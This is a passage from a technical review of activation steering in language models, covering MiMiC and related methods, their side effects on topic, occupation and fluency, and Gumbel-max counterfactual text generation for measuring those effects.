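After MiMiC, the toxicity probe classified 93.7% of the toxic activations as harmless, but the topic probe's accuracy fell to 41.7%. The corresponding figures were 79.5% and 47.9% after mean matching, and 99.4% and 40.1% after Activation Addition. Methods that removed more toxicity also tended to lose more information about the topic.

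Part of this loss may be unavoidable, because the topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Toxic text is more common in some topics than others, so a map that makes toxic activations resemble harmless ones also moves them towards the topics of harmless prompts.

The drop in topic accuracy does not show that MiMiC deleted information about the topic. If $W$ is invertible, the map can be reversed exactly, so the activations still contain all of that information, but in a form that makes the old probe less accurate. The model's output matrix also has fixed weights, so it too may be less effective at using the information in this form.

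### Undoing the map

Anyone who knows the map and has access to a steered activation $h'$ can recover the original:

$$h = \mu_s + W^{-1}(h' - \mu_t).$$

Simai and colleagues trained new toxicity probes on Qwen's steered activations, before and after undoing the steering map. After MiMiC, a new probe identified toxicity with 71.3% accuracy. Undoing the map raised accuracy to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unsteered activations.

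The probe probably reached only 71.3% at first because MiMiC had made toxicity harder to learn, so that figure understates how much information about toxicity remained. The higher accuracy after undoing the map does not necessarily mean that this step added information, since applying the same inverse to every activation only rearranges what was already there. The results for mean matching fit this explanation, because undoing its translation moves all activations by the same vector and left accuracy unchanged at 99.2%. That accuracy is higher than for unsteered activations, presumably because the original shift depends on the toxicity label and so adds information about it.

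When the autoencoder's output replaces the activation entirely, the change cannot be undone, because the activation passes through a code of 512 numbers. A new probe reached 77.1% on this output. This version cannot write usable text, with a perplexity of 2,807. The version that performed well in the generation test instead adds a correction to the original activation, and the researchers did not test whether that correction can be undone.

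Reversibility matters most when someone else receives the activations, for example as embeddings from which a sensitive attribute has supposedly been removed. A reader who sees only the generated text cannot invert the steering.

### Steering one behaviour and measuring others

Perplexity and topic accuracy cover only two kinds of side effect. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure many more, but they mostly test steering with mean differences and related methods. None of the three described here includes MiMiC.

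Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 15 measures of the intended effect, the side effects and the dependence on training data. For each of 500 concepts, they created 72 pairs of responses, only one of which in each pair expressed the concept. A language model then rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on how clearly they expressed the concept, how relevant they were to the instruction and how fluent they were. The table shows the changes for the smaller model, averaged over 50 concepts. A-PSR adds a learned direction at all layers, with a strength that varies by token.

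| Method | Concept gain, English prompts | Loss of relevance, English / other languages | Loss of fluency, English / other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

Steering with the mean difference had a third of the effect of prompting and much larger side effects. These side effects more than doubled when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, while the intended effect stayed the same. No method that changed activations had a stronger effect than prompting without also having larger side effects overall. That comparison weights eleven measures of side effects equally, so a user who cares about only one of them might rank the methods differently.

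Weak steering sometimes improved measures it was not meant to affect. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, these gains disappeared or turned into losses. This suggests that the direction encoded other properties along with the concept, since general damage to the model would not depend on the direction's sign.

Siu and colleagues studied side effects on other aspects of safety, using five steering methods on three models. Among other things, they steered the models towards less biased answers and fewer false statements, then measured the effects on the remaining areas, including reasoning, moral judgement and flattery of users. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y_d'$ the score afterwards, their two measures are

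$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d \in T} \frac{y_d' - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O} (y_d' - y_d)^2},$$

where $T$ contains the datasets for the steered behaviour and $O$ all the others. Raising a score from 0.80 to 0.84 closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, an effectiveness of 20%. Entanglement counts improvements as well as losses, because either is an unintended change.

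Steering against bias was always less than 20% effective, perhaps because the models already scored well. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. Moral and political judgements and social behaviours such as flattery changed most, by over 10% on Llama 3.1 8B and about 5% on the other models. Steering against false statements also shifted the models' political answers, by up to 25 percentage points to the right in one case and 28 to the left in another.

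To get these results, Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions too much (an average KL divergence above 0.1). Without this filter, steering against false statements worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases reduced these side effects. This worked poorly for bias, because the prompts were so similar to ordinary instructions that the steering switched on too often.

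In the most detailed study of side effects, Ong and colleagues measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours, such as brevity, thoroughness and showing initiative. They steered three models using mean differences and kept the strength within the range where the text remained intact. At each of five strengths, the model wrote four answers to each of 96 prompts, and another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.

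Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. One pattern explained around 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and many other behaviours changed with it.

The side effects between two behaviours often depended on which one was steered. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The similarity between two steering vectors cannot predict this difference, because it is the same in either order. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation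 in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23%.

Ong and colleagues made better predictions by representing the steered behaviour with its steering vector $v_i$ and the affected behaviour with a probe $r_j$ at a later layer. They used unsteered text to train the probes and a linear map $A$ that predicts activations a few layers later. The predicted effect of steering with $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is $r_j^\top A v_i$. Among the largest predicted side effects, the predicted sign was correct 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The method was less useful for predicting the size of an effect, which depended mainly on how sensitive the affected behaviour was to steering in general.

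## Measuring side effects with counterfactual text

Researchers usually measure side effects by scoring many steered and unsteered answers and attributing the difference in average scores to steering. This cannot show what steering changed in a particular text. A language model draws each word at random, so two texts from the same prompt usually differ even without steering. If two independent draws produce the same word half the time, two texts share their first five words only about 3% of the time. When a steered text and an unsteered one mention different cities, the cause may be steering or random sampling.

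*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a chatbot that says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. To find out what it would have added after "purple", one can replace the word and let the model continue. The model might then thank the user for asking, but it might also do that after "blue" if sampled again. To isolate the effect of the replacement, one has to reuse the original random draws. The model might then add that purple is the colour of lavender.

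Pairing texts in this way can also reveal effects that a comparison of groups misses. Chatzi and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct to generate fictional census records, which gave them 114 people with an income. The median income was the same for men and women. They then switched the sex in each record and regenerated everything after it using the same random draws. Most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose.

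### Three levels of causal questions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal reasoning. Association concerns patterns in observed data, such as how often texts about nursing contain "she". Intervention concerns the effect of changing something, such as how often new texts will contain "she" if one steers the model. Counterfactual reasoning concerns how an outcome that has already occurred would have differed, such as what the model would have written instead of a particular text if it had been steered and everything else had been equal. Knowing the steered model's exact probabilities is not enough to answer this, because they describe new texts. One also needs an account of how chance produced the original text.

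Snæbjarnarson and colleagues gave such an account in November 2024. The same four researchers published a revised version under a new title, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2025). Their method separates the model's computation from the random draws, infers the draws behind a given text, and reuses them to generate text with the steered model.

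### The Gumbel-max trick

The Gumbel-max trick draws words with the same softmax probabilities as ordinary sampling, but in another way. It adds an independent random number to each word's score and picks the word with the highest total:

$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\,\big[\,\ell_t(w) + u_t(w)\,\big].$$

Here $\ell_t(w)$ is the model's score for word $w$ at position $t$, and the noise $u_t(w)$ comes from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which $P(u \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. If $r$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, then $u = -\log(-\log r)$ has this distribution.

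The trick works because $e^{-(\ell+u)}$ has the same distribution as the waiting time of a timer that goes off at random with rate $e^{\ell}$. The timer with the highest total $\ell+u$ goes off first. The probability that a given timer goes off first is proportional to its rate, which is the softmax formula.

All the randomness is now in the noise. Given the noise for every word at every position, the model's scores determine the whole text. Reusing that noise with a different model therefore gives it exactly the same random draws.

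Chatzi and colleagues generate the original text themselves, so they can record the state of the random number generator at each position and reproduce the noise later. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues infer the noise from the text and the original model's scores, so their method also works when nobody recorded the draws. In principle, it even works for text written by a person, if one treats that text as though the model had sampled it.

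### Inferring the draws and replaying them

An observed word does not determine the noise, but it rules out all noise values with which another word would have won. The method samples from the values that remain. At each position of the original text, it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the total of the observed word from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_w e^{\ell(w)}$. The highest total always has this distribution, whichever word wins.
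2. Draw the total of every other word from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that word's own score and cut off at the winning total.
3. Subtract each word's score from its total, which leaves the noise.

The steered model then generates its own text from the start. At each position, it adds the inferred noise to its word scores and picks the word with the highest total. If the steered text runs longer than the original, the model uses fresh noise for the remaining positions.

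Suppose only three words can follow "The moth lives in". The model gives "forests" a score of 2, "gardens" 1 and "deserts" 0, which correspond to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. It wrote "forests". Now suppose steering for some unrelated purpose raises the score of "gardens" by 1. The table shows two samples of the noise.

| | forests | gardens | deserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
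| Steered score | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sample A: original total | 2.77 | 1.38 | −0.24 |
| Sample A: noise | 0.77 | 0.38 | −0.24 |
| Sample A: steered total | **2.77** | 2.38 | −0.24 |
| Sample B: original total | 2.22 | 1.66 | 0.22 |
| Sample B: noise | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Sample B: steered total | 2.22 | **2.66** | 0.22 |

In sample A, the steered model still writes "forests". In sample B, where "forests" had won by a smaller margin, the steered model writes "gardens". Both samples fit the original text equally well, so a single text has a distribution of counterfactuals.

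For a single position, the recipe gives the probability that the word stays the same in closed form. Let $p(v)$ be the original probability of word $v$, and let $\Delta(v)$ be how much more steering raises the score of $v$ than that of the observed word. Then

$$P(\text{unchanged}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_v p(v)\,\max\!\big(e^{\Delta(v)} - 1,\ 0\big)} .$$

In the example, only "gardens" contributes to the sum, and the result is 1/(1 + 0.245 × 1.718), or 70%. The next table gives the chance, under replayed noise and under fresh noise, that the next word is not "forests".

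| | Unsteered model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 33% | 53% |
| Replayed noise | 0% | 30% |

With fresh noise, a third of the texts change without any steering. With replayed noise, every change results from the steering.

### Interventions on unrelated Wikipedia text

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used this method to test whether targeted changes to a model affect text that has little to do with the target. They changed two models, GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, in several ways:

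- Fact editing with MEMIT, a method that alters some of a model's weights. One edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand. The researchers edited only GPT2-XL, because they could not get the edits to work on Llama 3.
- Steering towards female gender with MiMiC, on both models.
- Steering Llama 3 towards truthful answers by shifting activations in its attention layers.
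- Instruction tuning, for which they compared Llama 3 with its published Instruct version.

For each pair of original and changed models, they took the first five words of 500 random sentences from English Wikipedia and had the original model continue them by up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the noise and generated the counterfactual continuations. Few of these sentences should be about the Louvre or koalas, so a precise edit would leave almost all the continuations unchanged.

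The November 2024 version of the paper measured the shared prefix, the portion of the two texts that matches before their first difference. The median was about 50% of the text for fact editing, 30% for steering and 24% for instruction tuning. If the continuations were 25 tokens long and the chance of a first difference was the same at every token, that chance was about 5% per token for fact editing, 9% for steering and 11% for instruction tuning. Steered models therefore diverged from the original almost as early as instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to change their behaviour broadly.

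The 2025 version replaced the shared prefix with the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, relative to length. It reports 10–15% for the two fact edits and again finds fact editing the most precise intervention. Agreement after the first changed word lowers the edit distance but doesn't lengthen the shared prefix. Together, the figures from the two versions suggest that fact-edited texts often returned to the original wording after a difference, though the versions may differ in more than the measure.

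The sample texts show that gender steering can change details other than gender. Given the opening "Naarda plenirena is a species", Llama 3 placed the moth in Sri Lanka without steering and in New Guinea with gender steering. Both texts credit Warren with first describing the species. Without steering, GPT2-XL began a description of a film with K. Raghavendra Rao. After gender steering, the film starred David Arquette and Jodie Foster.

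Neither the shared prefix nor the edit distance shows whether a change in the text is a correction, a new error or a harmless rephrasing. After instruction tuning, Llama 3 changed an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player with the same date of birth, which the researchers count as a correction. In another case, both versions were wrong. The original model described Richard Joseph Grosh as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the tuned model described him as a politician, but he was an academic.

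The steering results also depend on how the researchers applied the gender map. They fitted it to professors' biographies but applied it to every token the model wrote, whatever the topic. A user who steers only men's biographies would avoid most of these side effects on unrelated text.

The truthfulness test is harder to interpret because its comparison may combine the effect of steering with that of instruction tuning. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues downloaded a published model with "instruct" in its name for this test, yet the printed samples of original text are the same as those in the gender test on Llama 3.

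The researchers also examined text that an edit is supposed to change, using 75 sentences generated by GPT2-XL that mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. Depending on the version of the paper, 55% or 60% of the counterfactuals placed the museum in Rome, and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details often changed with the city. One counterfactual changed the Louvre's founding from Bernard le Gendre in Paris in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in Rome in 1108. The researchers attribute such changes either to side effects of the edit or to the model's associations between a city and the text that follows. A pope fits Rome better, so it is debatable whether the change of founder is a fault.

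The share of texts that still mention Paris probably understates how well the edit works. Because the researchers selected sentences that mentioned Paris, the inferred noise tends to make "Paris" more likely. In the moth example, a text that originally said "forests" keeps the word 70% of the time, while a fresh sample from the steered model contains it only 47% of the time. Also, three of the eight prompts listed in the paper's appendix already contain the word "Paris", which no edit to the model can remove.

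### Other noise models give other counterfactuals

Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities, but so do other random mechanisms, which can lead to different counterfactuals. Experiments on the model's outputs cannot show which mechanism is right, because all of them give the same output probabilities.

A common alternative is inverse transform sampling. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into one segment per word, makes each segment as long as the word's probability, and draws a single number. With the three words in alphabetical order, the segments in the moth example are:

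| | deserts | forests | gardens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 to 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 1 |
| Steered model | 0 to 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.53 | 0.53 to 1 |

Suppose the original model wrote "deserts", which means the random number used to choose the word was below 0.09. Replaying that number through the steered model changes the word to "forests" 30% of the time, even though steering changed neither word's score. This result also depends on the words being in alphabetical order, and it disappears if "gardens" is placed between the two.

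Gumbel noise never produces this change. If "deserts" had the highest total, and neither its score nor that of "forests" has changed, "forests" cannot overtake it. The general property is called counterfactual stability. An observed word $w$ may change to another word $v$ only if steering multiplies the probability of $v$ by a larger factor than that of $w$:

$$\frac{p'(v)}{p(v)} > \frac{p'(w)}{p(w)} ,$$

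where $p'$ is the probability after steering. In the example, steering multiplies the probabilities of "forests" and "deserts" by 0.70 and that of "gardens" by 1.91, so the only permitted change is to "gardens".

A condition of this kind determines the counterfactual probabilities when there are only two possible words, but with more words, mechanisms other than Gumbel noise also satisfy it. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues therefore add an argument based on a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In that model, each option has a fixed value plus a random term, drawn independently from the same distribution for every option, and the person chooses the option with the highest sum. In 1977, John Yellott proved that with more than two options, this process yields softmax probabilities for every subset of the options only if the random terms have a Gumbel distribution.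 If we assume that a language model samples words in this way, the Gumbel-max counterfactuals are the only possible ones.

The argument depends on that assumption. Thurstone's form is attractive because it treats all words alike and does not depend on their order. But it is a modelling choice, and the theorem does not show that the software that generated a given text sampled this way. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues accept that other stable mechanisms may suit other purposes, such as reducing the variance of estimates. Chatzi and colleagues cite work by Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, who argue that stability needs justification in each application and sometimes permits counterfactuals it was designed to exclude.

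Stability can also fail when the model samples only from its most probable words, as chatbots commonly do. Even then, Chatzi and colleagues found that replaying the noise kept texts closer to the original than using fresh noise did. The Wikipedia experiment avoids this problem because the models sampled from their full vocabulary.

Some of the measured change does not depend on the noise model. In the example, steering raises the probability of "gardens" from 24% to 47%, so at least 22 in 100 original texts must change under any noise model. Gumbel noise changes exactly that many here, and inverse transform sampling in alphabetical order changes 25. With more words to choose from, Gumbel noise can also change more texts than necessary. The choice of noise model therefore affects what a particular text would have become more than it affects whether steering has side effects at all.

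### The noise floor

Replaying the inferred noise through an unchanged model should reproduce the original text exactly, but rounding can prevent this. Different hardware rounds numbers differently, which can change which word is chosen when two words have almost the same total. Even without random sampling, 232 of 1,000 unsteered continuations changed with the type of GPU. Simai and colleagues therefore never compare results on generated text from different runs.

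If 232 in 1,000 continuations of 20 tokens differ, the chance of a first difference is about 1.3% per token, compared with an estimated 9% for steering in the Wikipedia experiment. Rounding is unlikely to explain the Wikipedia results, because at 1.3% per token, 72% of 25-token texts would stay identical and the median shared prefix would be 100%. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also used a single type of GPU and 32-bit numbers, which should keep rounding errors small. But a difference of a few percentage points between two steering methods could come from hardware if researchers ran them on different machines.

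The measure is also very sensitive to small changes in the model. If steering raised the score of "gardens" by 0.1 instead of 1, its probability would rise from 24.5% to 26.4%. Few readers would notice this shift, which would change the word 1.9% of the time on average. But if every position shifted by this much, 38% of 25-word texts would differ somewhere. A short shared prefix can therefore result from many small shifts or a few large ones.

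After the first difference, the changed text itself affects what follows. Chatzi and colleagues show this by changing only the captain's name in a story about a sea captain, from Lyra to Maeve, without changing the model. With replayed noise, the beginning of the story stayed the same, but the ending changed. Lyra reaches for gold on an enchanted island and loses everything, while Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back.

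A larger test by Chatzi and colleagues gives some idea of how well replaying noise works after such a change. They had two models answer 2,000 questions, then replaced one random word in each answer and regenerated the text after it. They did this once with a word in the first half of the answer and once with a word in the second. In every sampling setting they tried, replayed noise kept the rest of the answer closer to the original than fresh noise did.

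Once the steered text differs from the original, later differences have two possible causes. Steering affects each word directly, and the earlier changes also give the model a different context. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in word choice accumulate quickly as the model writes. In gender steering, even the intended change from "he" to "she" alters the context for everything that follows. Comparing the original and steered models' probabilities along the original text would remove the second cause, because both models would read the same words, but it would not show what the steered model would have written.

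The replay also becomes less reliable when the two texts no longer line up, because the method assigns noise to positions rather than meanings. If the steered model inserts an extra word, each later word receives the noise inferred for the word that follows it in the original, which favours that following word. A single added adjective may therefore make the rest of the text diverge for reasons that have little to do with steering.

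An unchanged model is therefore too weak a baseline. A better one would apply a random change to the activations, like the random directions Ong and colleagues used, and generate text with the same noise. The Wikipedia experiment has no such control, so it shows that interventions alter unrelated text, but not how much of the alteration is specific to gender or truthfulness. Forcing a single word to change in the unsteered model would give a second baseline, which would measure how much of the alteration comes from the changed context alone. Another approach is to hold chosen content fixed in the steered text.

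Each counterfactual uses only one sample of the noise, so single examples need a further check. The same original sentence about the moth can lead to "forests" or "gardens", depending on the sample. When steering changes both the pronoun and the field of work in a biography, sampling the noise many times for that biography would show whether the new field recurs.

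## Occupation changes in gender-steered biographies

The experiment behind the Kyle Thompson example appears in the November 2024 version of the counterfactual study by Ravfogel and colleagues. The researchers fitted MiMiC at layer 16 to 15,000 pairs of men's and women's biographies, all of professors, and applied the map to every token the model generated. They then generated counterfactuals for 500 biographies, reusing the random draws inferred from each original text.

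Fitting the map to a single occupation excludes differences between occupations, such as nursing and surgery, but not differences within one, such as the subjects that male and female professors teach.

### How often the pronouns changed

The steered texts used the following pronouns:

| Pronouns in the steered text | Share | Texts out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Only female | 52.2% | 261 |
| Only male | 23.2% | 116 |
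| Both | 16.6% | 83 |
| None | 7.6% | 38 |

The four groups add up to 498 texts, so two are unaccounted for. Steering fully changed the pronouns in about half of the texts, with a sampling error of roughly ±4 percentage points. It left the pronouns unchanged in almost a quarter.

As in the Louvre test, the inferred noise makes the original wording more likely, but here it has little effect on the success rate. Suppose steering raised the probability of "she" from 10% to 60%, with "he" as the only alternative. A text that originally said "he" would then change to "she" 56% of the time, slightly less than the steered probability of 60%. For a male first name, "she" probably starts well below 10%, which makes this gap even smaller. Most of the failures must therefore come from the steering itself.

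### Which fields changed

In the full version of the Kyle Thompson example, his field changed from marketing and entrepreneurship to early childhood education. In another pair of texts, a professor of statistical genetics became a professor of educational technology. A third pair, about a chemist, differed only in the pronouns, so changing the gender does not always change the field.

Ravfogel and colleagues support these examples with a ranking of words by how much more or less probable they became after steering. They did not count how many of the 500 people changed field, or in which direction. Without such a count, a few striking examples are weak evidence of a systematic shift. Suppose 10% of the professors Llama 3 writes about work in education, and steering made the model choose a new field at random for half of the 500 people. About 25 of them would end up in education by chance,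 which is more than enough to produce several examples like Kyle Thompson.

The word ranking covers all the texts, which helps with this problem but doesn't solve it. A word can become more probable because many people moved into a field or because a few texts repeat it. A more direct method would be to label the field in each original and each counterfactual, then compare how many people moved into education with how many moved out. With 500 pairs, even a moderate imbalance would be visible.

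Random samples in the appendix show a more mixed pattern than the examples in the main text. Among five Llama 3 pairs, two of the steered texts keep "he", and the fields shift in several directions. The 2025 version of the paper drops the gender experiment from its main text and keeps only samples of this kind. Its five pairs for GPT2-XL, which the researchers also steered at layer 16, look like this:

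| Person | Field before steering | Field after steering | Pronoun before | Pronoun after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norton | Education policy | Political science and sociology | He | He |
| Xu | Not stated | Space technology | He | None |
| Fleischmann | Education | Microbiology and immunology | His | His |
| Schneider | Political science | Political science | None | He |
| Holzinger | Neuroscience | Neuroscience | She | He |

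None of the five steered texts has a female pronoun, and the only "she" in the unsteered texts became "he". If steering had produced exclusively female pronouns in 52.2% of GPT2-XL's texts, there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding no such text in a random sample of five, so the map probably worked less well on this model. Steering also moved both people in education out of that field, the opposite of what happened to Kyle Thompson.

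GPT2-XL's results also changed between the two versions of the paper. In the 2024 version, the film in the gender-steered description from the previous section stars David Arquette. In the 2025 version, it stars K. Raghavan, although the opening and the original text are the same. The researchers may have refitted the map or drawn a different sample of the noise. The gender-steered Llama 3 continuations of Wikipedia text are the same in both versions.

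Some changes of field may have nothing to do with gender. MiMiC depends on two estimated covariances, which would differ by chance even if men's and women's activations had exactly the same distribution. The worst case is when activations vary equally in every direction. With 15,000 biographies per group and 4,096 numbers per activation, sampling error alone would then change an activation's deviation from the mean by about 37% of its length, according to a first-order calculation. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the effect, but the error could still plausibly change one professor's field from education to virology and another's from virology to education. Mean matching would largely avoid this error, but the experiment did not include it for comparison.

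### Turning steered vectors back into text

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025) steered whole biographies at once in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, the published version of *Intervention Lens*. They encoded each biography as a single vector, the average of its word activations in the encoder GTR-base. They then applied MiMiC to that vector and converted the result back into text with an inversion model, which writes a first guess, encodes it, compares the encoding with the target vector, and revises the text to bring the two closer.

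The inversion model makes mistakes even when nobody has steered the vector. It paraphrases, and it often changes numbers and places. Avitan and colleagues therefore compared the steered texts with texts that the same model had reconstructed from unsteered vectors. For every word that occurred at least five times, they calculated the logarithm of

$$\frac{\text{frequency of the word in steered texts}}{\text{frequency of the word in reconstructed texts}} .$$

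They did this for 7,578 men's biographies steered towards women's and 6,982 women's biographies steered towards men's. Names, titles and pronouns account for many of the largest changes, as one would expect. Some of the other words with large changes concern work:

| Direction of steering | More frequent | Less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Men's to women's | newborn, maternal, geriatric, domestic, colleagues | enterprise, hardware, iot, founding, trustee, prof |
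| Women's to men's | developer, managers, llp, veterinary, esl | classrooms, caring, elder, refugee, runway |

Here "iot" presumably stands for "internet of things" and "llp" for "limited liability partnership", which appears in the names of law firms. Avitan and colleagues conclude that the encoder stores subtle cues correlated with gender, including a link between men's biographies and professional or technical terms. They also note that steering doctors' biographies towards women often changed "Dr." to "Ms."

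The lists need careful reading because many of the 30 rising and 30 falling words for each direction fit no pattern. For example, "patience" became rarer when men's biographies were steered towards women's, and "esl", which probably refers to teaching English as a second language, became more common when women's were steered towards men's. Several entries are strings of digits.

The formula gives more weight to the disappearance of a rare word than to a large change in the frequency of a common one. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added a smoothing term of one in a million. If they added it to each word's frequency and the texts contained 350,000 words, a word that fell from five occurrences to none would have a ratio of about 1 to 15. "He" would have to fall from 10,000 occurrences to below 700 to rank higher. The ranking is therefore a poor measure of how many biographies changed.

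The printed samples show what such a change can look like in a single text:

- A man certified by the American Board of Pediatrics became a woman certified by the "American Academy of Nurse Practitioners in Pediatrics". She had still attended medical school at Northwestern University.
- A man with a doctorate in business administration worked on data mining, information security and healthcare operations. After steering, the woman in the text worked on healthcare operations, e-health and patient satisfaction.
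- A nurse named Naomi, steered towards male, had a master's degree in cardiology instead of nursing. The text still called her "she".

The text about Naomi is the most informative of the three because an occupation-related detail, her degree, changed although the pronoun did not. The model therefore cannot have written "he" first and then chosen a degree to match. The inversion model generates text from the whole steered vector, which apparently moved far enough to change the degree but not the pronoun.

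A stronger version of the method, MiMiC+, moves the steered vector further by twice the difference between the group means. The printed formula subtracts the target mean from the source mean, which would move the vector back towards its original group, but the results point the other way, so the formula probably has a sign error. In one MiMiC+ sample, a man's credentials changed from MD to RN (registered nurse). In another, a Florida lawyer whose original biography named no speciality became a woman practising "all areas of family law", including child custody. Ordinary MiMiC gave the same lawyer a wider practice that also covered labour law, real estate and bankruptcy. Avitan and colleagues describe the extra details as stereotypical, and the contrast suggests that moving the vector further along the mean difference adds more of them.

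Steering worked more often here than in the experiment on professors. Annotators judged 86% of the men's biographies to be about women after MiMiC, compared with 10% before. The success rates in the two experiments measure different things, since an annotator can decide on a gender even if the pronouns are mixed. It may also be easier to change the gender of a text by editing a summary of the whole text than by having a model keep to the new gender word by word.

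### How much of the occupation survives in the text

Avitan and colleagues also used their steered texts to train occupation classifiers, which gives indirect evidence about whether steering changes occupations. They added a steered copy of each biography to the training data and kept the original's occupation label. If steering had regularly turned physicians into nurses, these labels would often have been wrong, and the classifiers should have become less accurate.

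| Training texts | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.4% | 14.3 |
| Reconstructed without steering | 81.5% | 13.7 |
| Original, with gender words removed | 85.3% | 11.2 |
| Original and MiMiC texts | 86.1% | 12.1 |
| Original and MiMiC+ texts | 85.8% | 10.6 |

The gap is the root mean square measure from the section on what steering achieves, in percentage points. Adding the MiMiC texts lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so most of them probably still fitted their occupation labels. This evidence is limited because the training data also included the original biographies, which could have outweighed some wrong labels. Training only on texts reconstructed without steering lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, which gives an idea of how much information the inversion model itself loses.

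The paper's claim that this augmentation reduces the gap more than removing gender words holds only for MiMiC+, which is also the version whose samples contain the most stereotyped additions. This may be because training on a text about a woman with a nurse's credentials, labeled "physician", teaches the classifier to rely less on such cues. The augmentation can therefore make a classifier fairer even if the texts are poor counterfactuals.

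### Gender steering on Llama 2

In tests published in October 2026, Simai and colleagues seem to have found a much smaller effect on occupation. They appended a fixed cue to each biography to make Llama 2 7B continue it, and steered the final-layer activation that the model uses to predict the next word. They fitted the maps to activations taken at the same point, using 50,000 to train their conditional autoencoder. The model then generated 40 tokens, taking the most probable one at each step.

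The first column of the table shows how often the model gave more probability to words of the target gender than to words of the original gender at the first steered step. The next two columns show how accurately newly trained probes predicted the profession and the original gender from the steered activation. The last column counts gendered words in the continuations.

| Method | Prefers target gender | Profession read | Original gender read | Perplexity | Target / original gender words |
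|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 56.2% | 78.1% | 2.28 | 27 / 13 |
| Mean matching | 81.4% | 56.2% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Activation Addition | 92.6% | 56.2% | 99.3% | 2.36 | 32 / 3 |
| MiMiC | 90.2% | 54.4% | 89.1% | 3.53 | 109 / 0 |
| Autoencoder, replacing the activation | 99.2% | 49.5% | 63.3% | 8.97 | 8 / 0 |
| Autoencoder, adding a correction | 89.5% | 56.1% | – | 2.46 | 39 / 0 |

After MiMiC, the probe's accuracy on profession was 1.8 points lower than without steering. This difference could partly be chance. With 1,000 test biographies, for example, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, although testing both probes on the same biographies would make the comparison more precise. Replacing the activation with the autoencoder's output lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, but it was also the only method that made the original gender harder to read.

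The loss of fluency was much clearer. MiMiC raised perplexity from 2.28 to 3.53, which means that the unsteered model assigned the average token about a third less probability. Some increase is unavoidable, because an unsteered model assigns "she" a low probability in a text about a man. But Activation Addition changed the preferred gender slightly more often than MiMiC did and raised perplexity only to 2.36, so the intended change explains little of MiMiC's increase.

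The text may also have become less natural because the model kept repeating the person's new gender. MiMiC's continuations contained 109 words of the target gender, four times as many as without steering and more than three times as many as with Activation Addition. The raw counts are harder to interpret, because even the unsteered continuations contained twice as many words of the target gender as of the original one, the reverse of what one would expect.

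For both MiMiC and full replacement by the autoencoder, the profession accuracy reported with the generated text is identical to the accuracy measured after steering a single activation. The probes evidently read the activation before the model had written anything, so the experiment measured fluency and gender in the text, but not whether the text still described the same profession.

### Classifiers that cannot adapt

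In the earlier test with fixed occupation classifiers, MiMiC lowered accuracy by more than 6 points on every model, compared with 1.8 points for a new probe on Llama 2. The models and activations differ, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of retraining. The autoencoder allows a closer comparison, because Simai and colleagues tested it with both kinds of classifier on the same three models. The table gives the losses in accuracy, in percentage points, when steering towards male:

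| Model | Fixed classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.5 | 0.6 |

A new classifier recovered most of the lost accuracy in each case. But its test converted everyone to male, including the men, for whom the conversion should change little.

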